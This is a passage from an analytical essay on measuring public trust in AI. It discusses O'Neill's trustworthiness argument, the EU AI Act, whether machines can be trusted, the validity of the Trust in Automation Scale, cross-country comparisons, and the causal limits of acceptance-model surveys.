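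Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sort the causes by where the decision goes wrong. People may not realise they can choose between the machine and doing the job themselves, they may misjudge how well each option would work, or they may judge correctly and knowingly take the worse option. A volunteer in the smoke who never saw the exit sign would belong in the first group, and lowering her trust in robots might not have helped her find the door.

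Two radiologists who accept the same wrong reading from an AI system may need different remedies. One thinks the system is better than she is, and feedback on its mistakes might change her mind. The other has doubted it for months but has only ninety seconds for each scan, and needs fewer scans to read. Since their override records could look identical, the easiest way for the hospital to tell them apart is to ask them why they accepted the reading.

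## The case for judging the AI system and not the public's trust

Surveys and override records both give information about people. A third group, mostly philosophers and lawyers, thinks governments should start with the AI system and the organisations that make and run it. If an AI scan reader misses one tumour in five, its error rate is the same whether 30% or 80% of the public trust AI.

### O'Neill's argument

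The philosopher Onora O'Neill developed this position for doctors, banks and public bodies before most people had used AI. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the aim of having more trust "stupid", because trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it. People who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine out of too little trust exposed their own and other people's children to measles. O'Neill therefore wants people to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

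Judging whether an AI system deserves trust requires evidence. O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability, and she judges them task by task. She would trust a certain teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. For an AI system that reads medical scans, competence would mean accuracy on the kinds of scan the hospital takes, honesty would mean that the maker reports the system's failures, and reliability would mean that the system works as well next year as it does now.

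Other people's trust can't replace evidence about the AI system itself. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill responds to the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong by saying that "they jolly well can". Polls have a further weakness, because pollsters ask about whole categories. Someone asked whether they trust fishmongers might sensibly reply "To do what?", but the poll doesn't offer that answer.

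O'Neill would rather have research on whether audits, inspections and similar checks improve institutions' behavior than more surveys of public trust. She admits this is much harder to study, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are doing. The evidence must also be usable by people who aren't experts. A patient can do little with a long technical file on an AI system that reads scans, just as few patients understand the consent forms they sign.

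As an example of usable evidence, she describes the shop where she buys socks. It takes them back without asking questions, and she trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. The maker of an AI scan reader might do the same by agreeing to pay for missed tumours. Patients could learn more from that promise than from an accuracy figure they can't interpret.

### Whether attitudes still matter

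O'Neill's argument is strongest against general polls like YouGov's, whose respondents aren't judging any particular system. It is weaker against a survey of radiologists who have used one AI scan reader for a year and seen the biopsy results. O'Neill is right that attitudes can diverge from the evidence, but these doctors' attitudes probably haven't diverged far, and a regulator should worry if most of them distrust the system.

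O'Neill also doubts that people mean what they tell pollsters. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, she notes that people who say they mistrust water companies still drink tap water, though they could boil it or buy bottles. She concludes that they do trust the companies. But drinking the water shows only that they rely on the companies, and someone may rely on a company they doubt because boiling every glass is a nuisance.

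O'Neill concedes that behaviour shows little when people have no choice, and that what they say is then the only evidence of mistrust. She thinks it is poor evidence, because people who can choose so often say one thing and do another. A claimant whose benefits depend on software has no choice. Poor evidence of what the claimant thinks still seems better than none, so her criticism weakens the argument from consent somewhat but doesn't defeat it.

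She has also used polls. British governments spent years imposing audits, targets and league tables on hospitals and schools while polls reported falling trust, and in 2002 she took this as a hint that the governments were imposing the wrong sorts of accountability. (In the later talk she thought the polls showed little change over twenty years.) The polls gave her a reason to look at the institutions, but she based her case on what the targets did to doctors and teachers. Attitude data therefore have a secondary role in her argument.

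### Trustworthiness by law

The European Union has gone furthest in writing trustworthy AI into law. In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main reason for the slow uptake of AI. Its 2021 proposal for an AI Act aimed both to promote uptake and to deal with the risks. High-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before going on the market, and any remaining risk had to be "acceptable". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) analysed the proposal's effect on public services in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, and argue that the Commission had in effect redefined "trustworthy" as "acceptably risky".

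Laux and colleagues mainly object to who would decide what is acceptable. How many missed tumours are too many is a value judgement, and under the proposal developers would make most such judgements about their own products. For many high-risk systems, they could choose between checking their own work and paying an outside assessor, who would have a motive to please a client who might come back. Laux and colleagues also object to settling what is acceptable before a system goes on sale, because they think trustworthiness depends on continuing checks and on institutions that answer for mistakes.

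They also doubt that a law can produce trust. A law can enforce trustworthiness, for instance through audits and penalties, but people may not notice the improvement or believe in it. When the United Kingdom began requiring annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, mistrust of scientists seems to have grown. People from groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reason to doubt credentials that others accept.

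Research on risk also leaves unclear whether people accept a technology's risks because they trust its regulators, or trust the regulators because they like the technology. In the first case, the AI Act works only if people already trust the Act and its enforcers. In the second, people's experience of AI will matter more than the law. Laux and colleagues searched for relevant studies and found 541 papers on AI, trust and the public sector. Only nine were empirical studies of what affects citizens' trust when public institutions use AI, and none of those had participants from the EU.

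The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that Article 1 still includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the final law more favourably. On its reading, the CE mark, which high-risk systems must carry to move freely in the EU market, stands in for evidence that ordinary people can't assess, and officials oversee the certification behind it. That is a fair answer to the problem of expertise, and most people buy a kettle on the same basis, but it doesn't remove the worry about assessors who depend on the companies they assess.

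### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think surveys of trust in AI start from a mistake, because people can rely on a machine but can't trust it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) tests this idea against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what you need. On the affective account, you also expect them to act out of goodwill towards you, and on the normative account you expect them to honour an obligation.

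Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance by asking whether a failure would be a betrayal. Someone whose lift breaks down is disappointed, while someone whose friend gives away a secret is betrayed. An AI system has no goodwill and can't answer for its actions, so it doesn't meet the affective or normative accounts of trust. It meets the rational account, but Ryan thinks that account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears the law. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

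Ryan thinks "trustworthy" is the wrong word for AI and that using it does harm. If a hospital calls its scan reader trustworthy, the blame for a missed tumour can shift from the people who built and bought the software to the software itself. He thinks patients can still trust or distrust the company and the hospital.

Others reply that people don't use the word this way. *Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics, notes that drivers think they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and that anyone who ties trust to betrayal has to explain why all these drivers are mistaken. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose account *Beyond the algorithm* describes, think goodwill is unnecessary. For them, a system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its designers' intentions and its history of successful performance.

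*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ordinary usage can't settle what trust is, but it matters to pollsters, who need respondents to find their questions meaningful.

Ferrario (2025) notes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers don't agree on what trust between people is, so anyone who applies one of their accounts to machines has to justify the choice. He tries to avoid this dispute by treating trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has. It rises as people check less and as they become more confident that the system will succeed.

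Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who relies appropriately on an AI system. Bob's colleagues do too, but Bob also studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. On Ferrario's account, Bob trusts the system less than they do. Critics say this account leaves out the moral and emotional side of trust. Ferrario answers that they are applying expectations from human relationships to AI. He accepts that nobody has yet tested the quantitative account systematically.

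Under Ferrario's account, researchers could change a feature of a system and measure whether doctors check its output less while still catching its mistakes. By that measure, however, a rushed radiologist who doubts the system but has no time to check its output would seem to trust it a great deal, unless the researchers also asked how confident she was in it.

A respondent who tells a pollster that she doesn't trust AI might mean that she expects wrong answers, suspects the company, or believes a machine can't care about her. The government can respond to the first complaint with test results and to the second with a regulator, but it can do little about the third. A more useful questionnaire would ask how often she expects a named system to be right on a given task and, separately, whether she trusts its maker to report faults and its users, such as a hospital, to act on them. Even then,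 her answers would not show whether the system or the company deserved her trust.

### When trust becomes a target

Suppose a health ministry promises to raise the share of patients who trust its scan reader from 50% to 60%. It could improve the software, which patients may never notice, or announce that a doctor checks every reading. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which more people preferred an AI-assisted nursing care plan to one made without AI if they heard that a human was still involved in the decision. They warn that such an assurance can raise trust even if the human has almost no effect on the outcome. If the doctors have no time to disagree with the software, the ministry can meet its target while just as many tumours are missed. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so many organisations will be able to offer this reassurance.

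O'Neill saw organisations manipulate other targets too. Hospitals could cut waiting lists faster by favouring certain procedures over more urgent ones, and schools could choose an exam board with easier papers. A trust score is even easier to manipulate, because an organisation can raise it just by talking. Busuioc and Maggetti complain in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust* that debates about AI are full of "levers" for raising citizens' trust, often with little regard for whether the technology deserves it. O'Neill remarks that political parties and advertisers like attitude polls because the polls help them influence the people who hold those attitudes.

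A trust target can also discourage honesty. Laux and colleagues cite British research on data science in government which suggested that public engagement may lower trust if it highlights too many hypothetical risks. If a ministry published its scan reader's poor results on children, it would give parents the evidence they need, but its trust score might well fall.

### The reply from the survey side

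Advocates of surveys can use O'Neill's vaccine example too. The MMR vaccine deserved trust, but children were still at risk because some parents refused it. More safety data alone might not have persuaded those parents, and to reach them, health officials needed to know who they were and what they feared. Likewise, a government that evaluates only an AI system won't find out whether people mistrust it without good reason.

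Laux and colleagues take this danger seriously despite their doubts. They cite an experiment in which Americans were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would judge it, even though they accepted that the algorithm might be quicker and cheaper. Falling support for a public institution can in turn make its service worse.

The other reply is that trustworthiness isn't purely a technical matter. The European Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including fairness, transparency and societal well-being as well as safety, and no test can settle how much unfairness is too much. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for attention to both societal expectations and technical robustness. Experts know more than the public about how AI fails, but Laux and colleagues point to political theorists who deny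 that this knowledge entitles experts to more political power over which failures to accept.

The public's values can be uncomfortable, though. In one study that Laux and colleagues review, respondents thought it worse for an algorithm that predicts reoffending to clear someone who then reoffends than to flag someone who would not have. Many criminal justice systems lean the other way, to protect the innocent. If a government adjusted such an algorithm to suit the respondents, it would flag more people who were never going to reoffend, and a court might reasonably object. Still, by asking about particular mistakes, the researchers found a preference that legislators could debate and that a question about trust in AI would have missed.

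## Whether trust questionnaires measure trust in AI

When a health ministry surveys radiologists about their AI scan reader, the score might measure trust, but it might also measure how pleasant the software is to use or how readily radiologists agree with questionnaire statements. The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale is a good test case because researchers use it more than any other trust questionnaire, and two teams have recently tested it on AI.

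### Twelve statements from a list of words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust. Working for the US Air Force, they set out to base one on what ordinary English speakers associate with the word "trust". Seven graduate students in linguistics and English suggested and sorted words, producing a list of 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. The team kept 30 words, and 30 more students rated the similarity of the words in each of the 435 possible pairs. Only ten of those 30 students had machines in mind, while the others were thinking of trust between people or trust in general.

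A cluster analysis, which groups items that people rate as similar, produced 12 clusters for machines, and the team wrote a statement for each. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", express distrust. The other seven, such as "I am confident in the system", are positive.

Oddly, the cluster behind "The system is reliable" includes the words "love" and "friendship". Another item, "I am familiar with the system", seems to measure experience rather than trust. Suppose a radiologist has watched an AI scan reader miss tumours for a year. If she marks 7 for familiarity and a newcomer marks 1, that item raises her average over the 12 items by half a point relative to the newcomer's, even though her experience may be the reason she doubts the system.

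Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a continuum because ratings of how strongly words relate to each had a correlation of about −.95. But that correlation is across words, so it shows that people associate "honesty" with trust and "cheat" with distrust. Ratings of how words relate to pleasure and pain would probably show a similar pattern, even though a marathon runner can feel both at once. The study can't show whether one person can trust and distrust the same system, because each student rated the words for either trust or distrust, never both, and nobody rated an actual machine.

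Reviewers at George Mason University, who grade questionnaires for research on people and robots, found that the published version of this work met six of their 13 criteria. It didn't define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. It also didn't explain how the team had turned words into statements, or say whether anyone had tested the statements. Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal that still needed validating. They suggested letting a system get worse to see whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower.

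*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered, along with evidence that it skews answers towards the positive. A hospital that reads an average of 4.5 as mild approval, because the midpoint is 4, may therefore be misreading its result. The skew matters less when a hospital compares two groups of doctors, provided that it affects both groups equally.

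### One score or two

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran a much larger test and registered their hypotheses in advance. They had 1,485 Americans each watch two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the bad car approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the scale with "AI" in place of "system".

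The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. On the seven positive items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, while the good car averaged 4.10 and the bad one 2.06. This is reassuring, but it was an easy test, since any useful questionnaire would detect a chatbot that says the sky is brown. A hospital would want to know whether the scale can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%.

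The more consequential result came from a factor analysis, a way of working out how many separate things a set of items measures. A factor model, like the one in the Melbourne and KPMG study, has an equation for each item, in which the factor might be trust:

answer = loading × factor + error

The loading is the strength of the link between the factor and the item. If the answers and factors are on a standard scale, the model predicts that two items that share a factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so two trust items with loadings of .9 should correlate at .81. If distrust is negative trust, a distrust item might have a loading of −.9, and its correlation with a trust item should be −.81. If trust and distrust are separate factors that correlate at −.7, a trust item and a distrust item that each have a loading of .9 on their own factor should correlate at only .9 × .9 × −.7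 = −.57. Researchers can compare each model's predictions with the actual correlations for all 66 pairs of items and see which model fits better.

Scharowski and colleagues got these results:

| Measure of fit | Usual target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |
| Root mean square error of approximation | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| Standardised root mean square residual | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |

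The one-factor model misses every target. The two-factor model does better on all of them but still misses one by a wide margin, so it probably doesn't fully explain the answers either.

In this study, people's trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. That figure probably overstates how closely the two are related, because it pools answers about good and bad systems, and almost anyone will trust a bad system less and distrust it more. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −.46 among people who watched the same video.

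If trust and distrust are separate, a single score can hide an important difference. Researchers who want one score usually reverse the distrust answers, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12. Suppose a radiologist who has never used the scan reader has no opinion and answers "not at all" to everything, which gives her a score of 3.5. A colleague who uses it daily trusts it on adults but is very suspicious of it on children. He averages 5 on the trust items and 6.6 on the distrust items, so his score is also 3.5. She needs a demonstration, while he may have found a fault that the hospital should look into. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise reporting trust and distrust only as separate scores.

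The two factors may instead reflect wording, since all five distrust items are negative statements. People who tend to tick high numbers will score high on both groups of items, and people who skim may miss that a statement is negative. Either habit would separate the two groups of items even if each person had a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues concede this, but they point out that positive feelings correlated with trust at .41 and with distrust at only −.17, while negative feelings correlated with distrust at .46 and with trust at −.32. If distrust were just trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair should be about the same size. But a habit of ticking high numbers would produce the same pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones.

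### Three statements that do almost as well

The best evidence for the scale comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, in which McGrath and colleagues report four studies with 902 Americans. Participants read short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app and an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The systems performed well in some descriptions and badly in others. Two of the studies instead varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. In the first two studies, trust measured with the full scale was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the good versions than for the bad ones, which is a large difference.

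In the first study, trust scores were also the only significant predictor of whether people intended to follow the system, after controlling for age, education, gender and whether they had read about a good or a bad system. The full model explained more than 70% of the variance in intention. Scores were usually related to people's general tendency to trust machines but mostly unrelated to their tendency to trust other people, so the scale is unlikely to measure only a generally trusting disposition.

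McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three statements, so that researchers can repeat it during a task without much interruption:

- I am confident in the AI assistant
- The AI assistant is reliable
- I can trust the AI assistant

In new samples, the short form also distinguished good systems from bad ones, and in one study it predicted intention almost as strongly as the full scale (coefficients of 0.75 and 0.83). The link with intention is less surprising because McGrath and colleagues chose the three items partly for their correlation with intention in the first two studies, and one of the intention items, "I would follow the system's recommendation", is close to a statement of trust.

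The short form has a Cronbach's alpha of .97. For three items, that implies an average correlation between them of about .92, so filling it in is close to answering the same question three times. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, advise keeping alpha below .95, or even below .9, because higher values suggest redundant items. Redundancy does little harm if a hospital only wants to know whether opinion of its scan-reading AI has changed since last week.

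The two teams' results are mostly compatible, since both found two factors and say that the wording might be responsible. The three statements that McGrath and colleagues chose for their short form all belong to the positive group, so it measures what Scharowski and colleagues would call trust and leaves out distrust. The teams mainly disagree about the full 12 items, which McGrath and colleagues average into one score, partly because the high alpha suggests that the items measure something similar.

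Alpha can't support that conclusion, because it can be high even when the items form two fairly distinct groups. Suppose that the trust items correlate with one another at .6, that the distrust items do too, and that trust items correlate with reversed distrust items at only .35. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is then .47, which gives an alpha of .91. Scharowski and colleagues have the better argument on this point, unless the wording of the items turns out to explain the whole split between the two groups.

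Neither team showed that the score measures trust. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires something to be at stake, and a paid volunteer who reads about a diagnosis app can't be harmed by it. Scharowski and colleagues asked their viewers to rate each scene's risk from 0 to 100. The good chatbot scored 8 and the good car 39, yet their trust scores differed by only half a point. It seems safer to say that the items measure how good people think a system is, and the Melbourne and KPMG study found that more people think well of AI than are willing to trust it.

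People may also not distinguish between the qualities that trust scales are meant to separate. *The persuasive power of large language models* modelled benevolence and integrity as separate factors, but the two correlated at .966, so its respondents apparently made almost no distinction between an AI that means well and one that is honest.

### Thirty scales and many rewordings

The Trust in Automation Scale is at least well studied. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology, plus many single questions. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) describes a different questionnaire with almost the same name, which Körber published in 2019. One of its 19 items is "The developers are trustworthy", which is a judgement about a company. Two papers that report a "Trust in Automation" score may therefore be based on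 quite different questions.

Researchers keep developing new scales. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, built one with 16 items for laypeople who use medical AI, partly because most studies that adapt older questionnaires don't test the adapted version. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, found four dimensions of trust, including perceived risk, among users in China and the United States. The Melbourne and KPMG team had treated perceived risk as a possible influence on trust and found that it had almost none. If perceived risk is part of trust, that finding is hard to interpret. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) presents another scale and averages its three subscales into one score.

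Researchers also alter the scales they borrow. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, often by replacing "system" with "AI". People judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so even this small change can affect their answers. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of altered versions of the Trust in Automation Scale, warns that changing parts of a tested questionnaire can easily invalidate the original testing.

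*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles that measured trust in AI with more than one item. Thirteen gave no clear definition of trust, and 13 others started from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition. Nearly all 45 asked about competence or something like it, but only 24 included qualities such as benevolence or care. If trust is high in one study and low in another, a minister can't assume that people disagree, because the studies may have measured different things.

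Razin and Feigh are more hopeful. They compared the best-supported questionnaires, matched up items that went by different names, and concluded that the field is converging on a common structure of trust. That may well be true of the best questionnaires, but it is little help with homemade ones, which a ministry that commissions a survey is likely to get.

### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

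Respondents to national polls have different ideas of what AI is, and some academic studies have the same problem. Eight of the articles that Aquilino and colleagues reviewed used questions about AI in general, and in one the category ranged from voice assistants to fitness trackers.

A poll's result can change when people start to associate "AI" with a different technology, even if they trust each technology as much as before. Suppose 60% of people trust chatbots and 20% trust self-driving cars. If half of the respondents think of chatbots when they hear "AI" and half think of cars, the poll will show 40% trust. If chatbots become more popular and the share of respondents who think of them rises to 80%, the poll will show 52%.

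ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2024 surveys that Melbourne and KPMG compared, so some of the fall in trust might come from a change in what people pictured when asked about AI. The team reduced this problem by asking most respondents about a particular use, such as AI in hiring. Pollsters could reduce it further by naming a system and a task.

Pollsters also ask people how much they know about AI, but the answers may be a poor measure of what people actually know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that gave the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test, and found a correlation of .055 between the two, which is close to zero. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure isn't conclusive.

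Still, it should make officials cautious about the Australian finding that people who claimed to know AI very well were far more likely to trust the government's use of it. Some of them may simply be confident people. Verí also describes a study of 800 Israeli adults in which certain kinds of knowledge, as measured by a test, were associated with lower trust in generative AI.

### Comparing countries

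To compare average trust between countries, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that the items work in the same way in each country. The factor model for this purpose has one more term:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept is the part of the average answer to an item that doesn't depend on how much people trust the system. Suppose two countries have the same average trust, 4, and the loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 0 in the first country and 0.6 in the second, where people are more inclined to agree with a stranger's questions. The survey averages will be 4.0 and 4.6, and a newspaper will report that the second country trusts AI more.

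Researchers test for invariance in steps, checking first whether the items fall into the same groups in each country (configural invariance), then whether the loadings match (metric invariance), and then whether the intercepts match (scalar invariance). Matching loadings are enough to compare how strongly trust is linked to something else across countries, but comparing average trust also requires matching intercepts.

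Sun and colleagues count this among the checks that researchers don't consistently run on trust scales. Yang and Ma (2026) ran it on a scale of trust in scientists in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysing answers to 12 items from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The groups of items and the loadings matched across countries and regions, but the intercepts did not. Yang and Ma then tried alignment, which estimates averages while allowing for some differences in how items work. It gave usable results for only two of the scale's four qualities, benevolence and openness.

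Ranking the countries again with the aligned scores changed the positions of 62 of the 68. The typical country moved three places and one moved 15, but the overall order barely changed (rank correlation of .97). Most of the movement came from dropping the other two qualities, since alignment alone moved the typical country only one place. The original study had also reported an association between populist attitudes to science and lower trust, which no longer appeared with the new scoring.

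If surveys of trust in AI behave like this one, Nigeria and Finland, the top and bottom of the Melbourne and KPMG ranking, will stay far apart under any scoring method, but a government's claim to have overtaken two neighbours will be based on noise. Yang and Ma note that some researchers think the worry about invariance is overblown and that imperfect measures can still support valid comparisons. That is easier to accept for the 54-point gap between Nigeria and Finland than for a three-point gap.

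*Conditional Values* (2026) models attitudes to AI in 24 countries and includes several checks on comparability. Limiting the analysis to items with enough answers in every country gave nearly identical results. But the study notes that its checks don't establish that the questions mean the same thing in each language.

### Answers from machines

Most of the data in this debate comes from people who answer online surveys for money. Scharowski and colleagues paid £1.50 for a survey that took 11 minutes on average. To catch careless participants, they included two items that told people which answer to select, and at the end they asked participants to rate the quality of their own data. They lost 15 of 1,500 people, and they don't list failure to follow an instruction among the reasons.

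Checks like these catch bored respondents but offer little protection against someone who has a chatbot fill in the form. A language model can follow an instruction to select a particular answer, and it is unlikely to report that its data is poor.

The damage depends on how many answers are fake and which way they lean. If 40% of real people trust AI, and a tenth of the responses come from bots that always say yes, the survey reports 46%. Bots that imitate the average respondent would leave the headline figure unchanged but shrink the differences between groups, because they would give the same answers whatever age or income they claimed. Removing the fake answers won't recover the views of people who had a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. This is a particular problem for surveys of trust in AI, because those people already rely on AI.

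### Tests that would settle it

A simple test would resolve the dispute over one score or two. Researchers could write each idea in both directions, for example "The scan reader misleads me" and "The scan reader never misleads me", alongside "I can depend on the scan reader" and "I can't depend on the scan reader". If the answers group by topic, trust and distrust are separate attitudes and need separate scores. If they group by positive and negative wording, the second factor is an artefact of the wording, and a single score is defensible.

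To learn whether the scores measure trust, researchers need to run the experiment that Jian and colleagues proposed in 1998, with something at stake and realistic changes in the system's quality. Radiologists could use software to read archived scans, with a bonus for accuracy, while the software's error rate rises by a few points over several weeks. If the scale measures trust, ratings should fall as errors increase, and the radiologists whose ratings fall most should be the ones who start rejecting more of the software's readings. Scharowski and colleagues also suggest checking whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If it does, the three-item form leaves out distrust, the part a safety regulator most needs.

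Researchers should test national surveys for invariance before ranking countries, and a government could repeat some of the questions face to face with a random sample. If those answers differed from the online ones, there would be several possible causes, including that online panels have too few people who avoid technology. If the answers matched, the government could worry much less about bots.

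## Whether acceptance studies show what drives trust and use

In the Melbourne and KPMG model, one arrow runs from confidence in rules and institutions to trust, and another runs from trust to acceptance of AI. The arrows in an acceptance model come from the researchers' theory. The survey answers supply only correlations, so they can't establish that better safeguards will raise trust or that more trust will raise use. A minister can easily read the model as showing both, and the European Commission reasoned in much the same way in its 2020 White Paper.

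### Rival models that fit equally well

Suppose a survey asks radiologists how well the law protects patients from faulty AI ("safeguards"), how far they trust their scan reader, and how often they use it. Trust correlates with the safeguards score at 0.60 and with use at 0.50, while safeguards and use correlate at 0.30. A researcher who believes in the levers would draw this model:

safeguards → trust → use

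In a chain like this, the correlation between the two ends should be the product of the links, and 0.60 × 0.50 is indeed 0.30. A colleague might think that radiologists come to trust the software by using it, and then assume that the law must be adequate because nothing has gone wrong:

use → trust → safeguards

Here the product is 0.50 × 0.60, which is also 0.30. Fit statistics cannot distinguish the two models, because both reproduce all three correlations exactly. But if a ministry raised confidence in the safeguards by one standard deviation, the lever model predicts that use would rise by 0.30 standard deviations, while the other predicts no change. A third model, in which trust comes first and shapes both other answers, fits just as well. Under that model, better safeguards would not increase use, but raising trust in some other way would.

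Good fit is still some evidence for a model. If safeguards and use had correlated at 0.50, none of these models would have fitted without an extra arrow. But the rival models fit well too, so fit doesn't favor one over another.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a one-off survey of 115 students, found that frequent users trust ChatGPT more and concluded that behaviour drives trust. Pitts and Motamedi, who also surveyed students only once, treat trust as a cause of the intention to use AI. Both could be right, since use and trust may reinforce each other.

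Questioning the same people several times helps separate cause from effect, because a later answer can't cause an earlier one. *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI* (2025) used three rounds of answers from US employees. Trust based on weighing costs and benefits led to trust based on beliefs about the AI, which led to trust based on feelings. But feelings also strengthened later beliefs, and beliefs affected the later weighing of costs and benefits. Such a panel can still mislead if something it doesn't measure changes the answers. For example, if an employer gives one team better software, the team might think better of AI in spring and grow fonder of it by summer, without either change causing the other.

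### How a shared answering habit distorts correlations

The correlations may also be too high. A radiologist who gives high ratings out of good nature will do so for both trust and usefulness. Researchers call the resulting correlation common method variance because it comes from how they collected the answers.

Suppose a person's attitude accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, a shared answering habit for 20% and random noise for 20%:

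score = √0.6 × attitude + √0.2 × habit + √0.2 × noise

If the habit has nothing to do with the attitudes, two such scores correlate at

observed correlation = 0.6 × true correlation + 0.2

A true correlation of 0.20 therefore appears as 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so it rises from 4% to 10%. Two unrelated attitudes would appear to correlate at 0.20.

The distortion inflates weak correlations most. At a true correlation of 0.50, the inflation from the habit and the dilution from the noise cancel out, and a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.68. If the researcher replaced one questionnaire score with a perfect record of behaviour, the true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.15, slightly too low because the remaining score is imperfect.

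Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, looked for this distortion in research on the technology acceptance model (TAM). They collected 75 data sets that gave the correlation between perceived usefulness and use. Every study measured usefulness with agree–disagree items or similar rating scales, but the studies measured use in different ways:

| How the study measured use | Example | Average correlation with usefulness |
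|---|---|---|
| Computer records | Time logged by the system | 0.16 |
| Respondent's own figure | "How many hours did you spend last week on this system?" | 0.29 |
| Frequency categories | "How often do you use this system?" | 0.42 |
| Agree–disagree item | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 |

Ratings of usefulness correlated more strongly with use when the question about use more closely resembled the questions about usefulness. Those ratings explained 35% of the variance in use when both were measured with agree–disagree items, but under 3% when use was measured from computer records. How studies measured use accounted for 56% of the variation between them, far more than whether the respondents were students or which usefulness scale researchers chose.

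Sharma and colleagues also estimated that the correlation would be 0.01 if they removed the shared method entirely and allowed for differences between the studies. The evidence is too weak to support that estimate, because fewer than 13 of the 75 data sets used computer records, and those records have faults of their own. For example, someone who finds a program useful may finish her work sooner and log fewer minutes. The rising pattern is more convincing, and it remained when Sharma and colleagues left out the computer records.

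Three years earlier, Malhotra and colleagues had concluded that the bias in information systems research was not substantial. They estimated it with a marker variable, an unrelated question whose correlations with the other answers are taken to measure the bias. Sharma and colleagues reply that this technique has not been shown to work. Other evidence supports them on the narrower point about use. Straub and colleagues had challenged TAM in 1995 with a single study that compared self-reported with recorded use. In 2021, Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's accounts of their digital media use with logs, and found only a moderate correlation.

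Many acceptance studies of AI, including Pitts and Motamedi's, measure both trust and intention on agree–disagree scales, the combination most open to this distortion. Computer records can't correct these ratings, because a computer can log use but not intention.

### A model rebuilt from newspapers

Even if respondents have no habit of agreeing, their answers might correlate because the questions use related words. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested how much of the technology acceptance model (TAM) they could reconstruct without surveying anyone.

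Gefen and Larsen used latent semantic analysis, which gives each word a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, based on which words occur in the same documents. Words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. The technique places a sentence by adding up the positions of its words, ignoring grammar and word order. They built one space from 84,836 business articles and another from 162,929 newspaper articles, all published between 1998 and 2007 and chosen because they mentioned the chief executive of a large American company. They placed the 15 TAM items in each space and treated the closeness of two items as if it were a correlation between people's answers.

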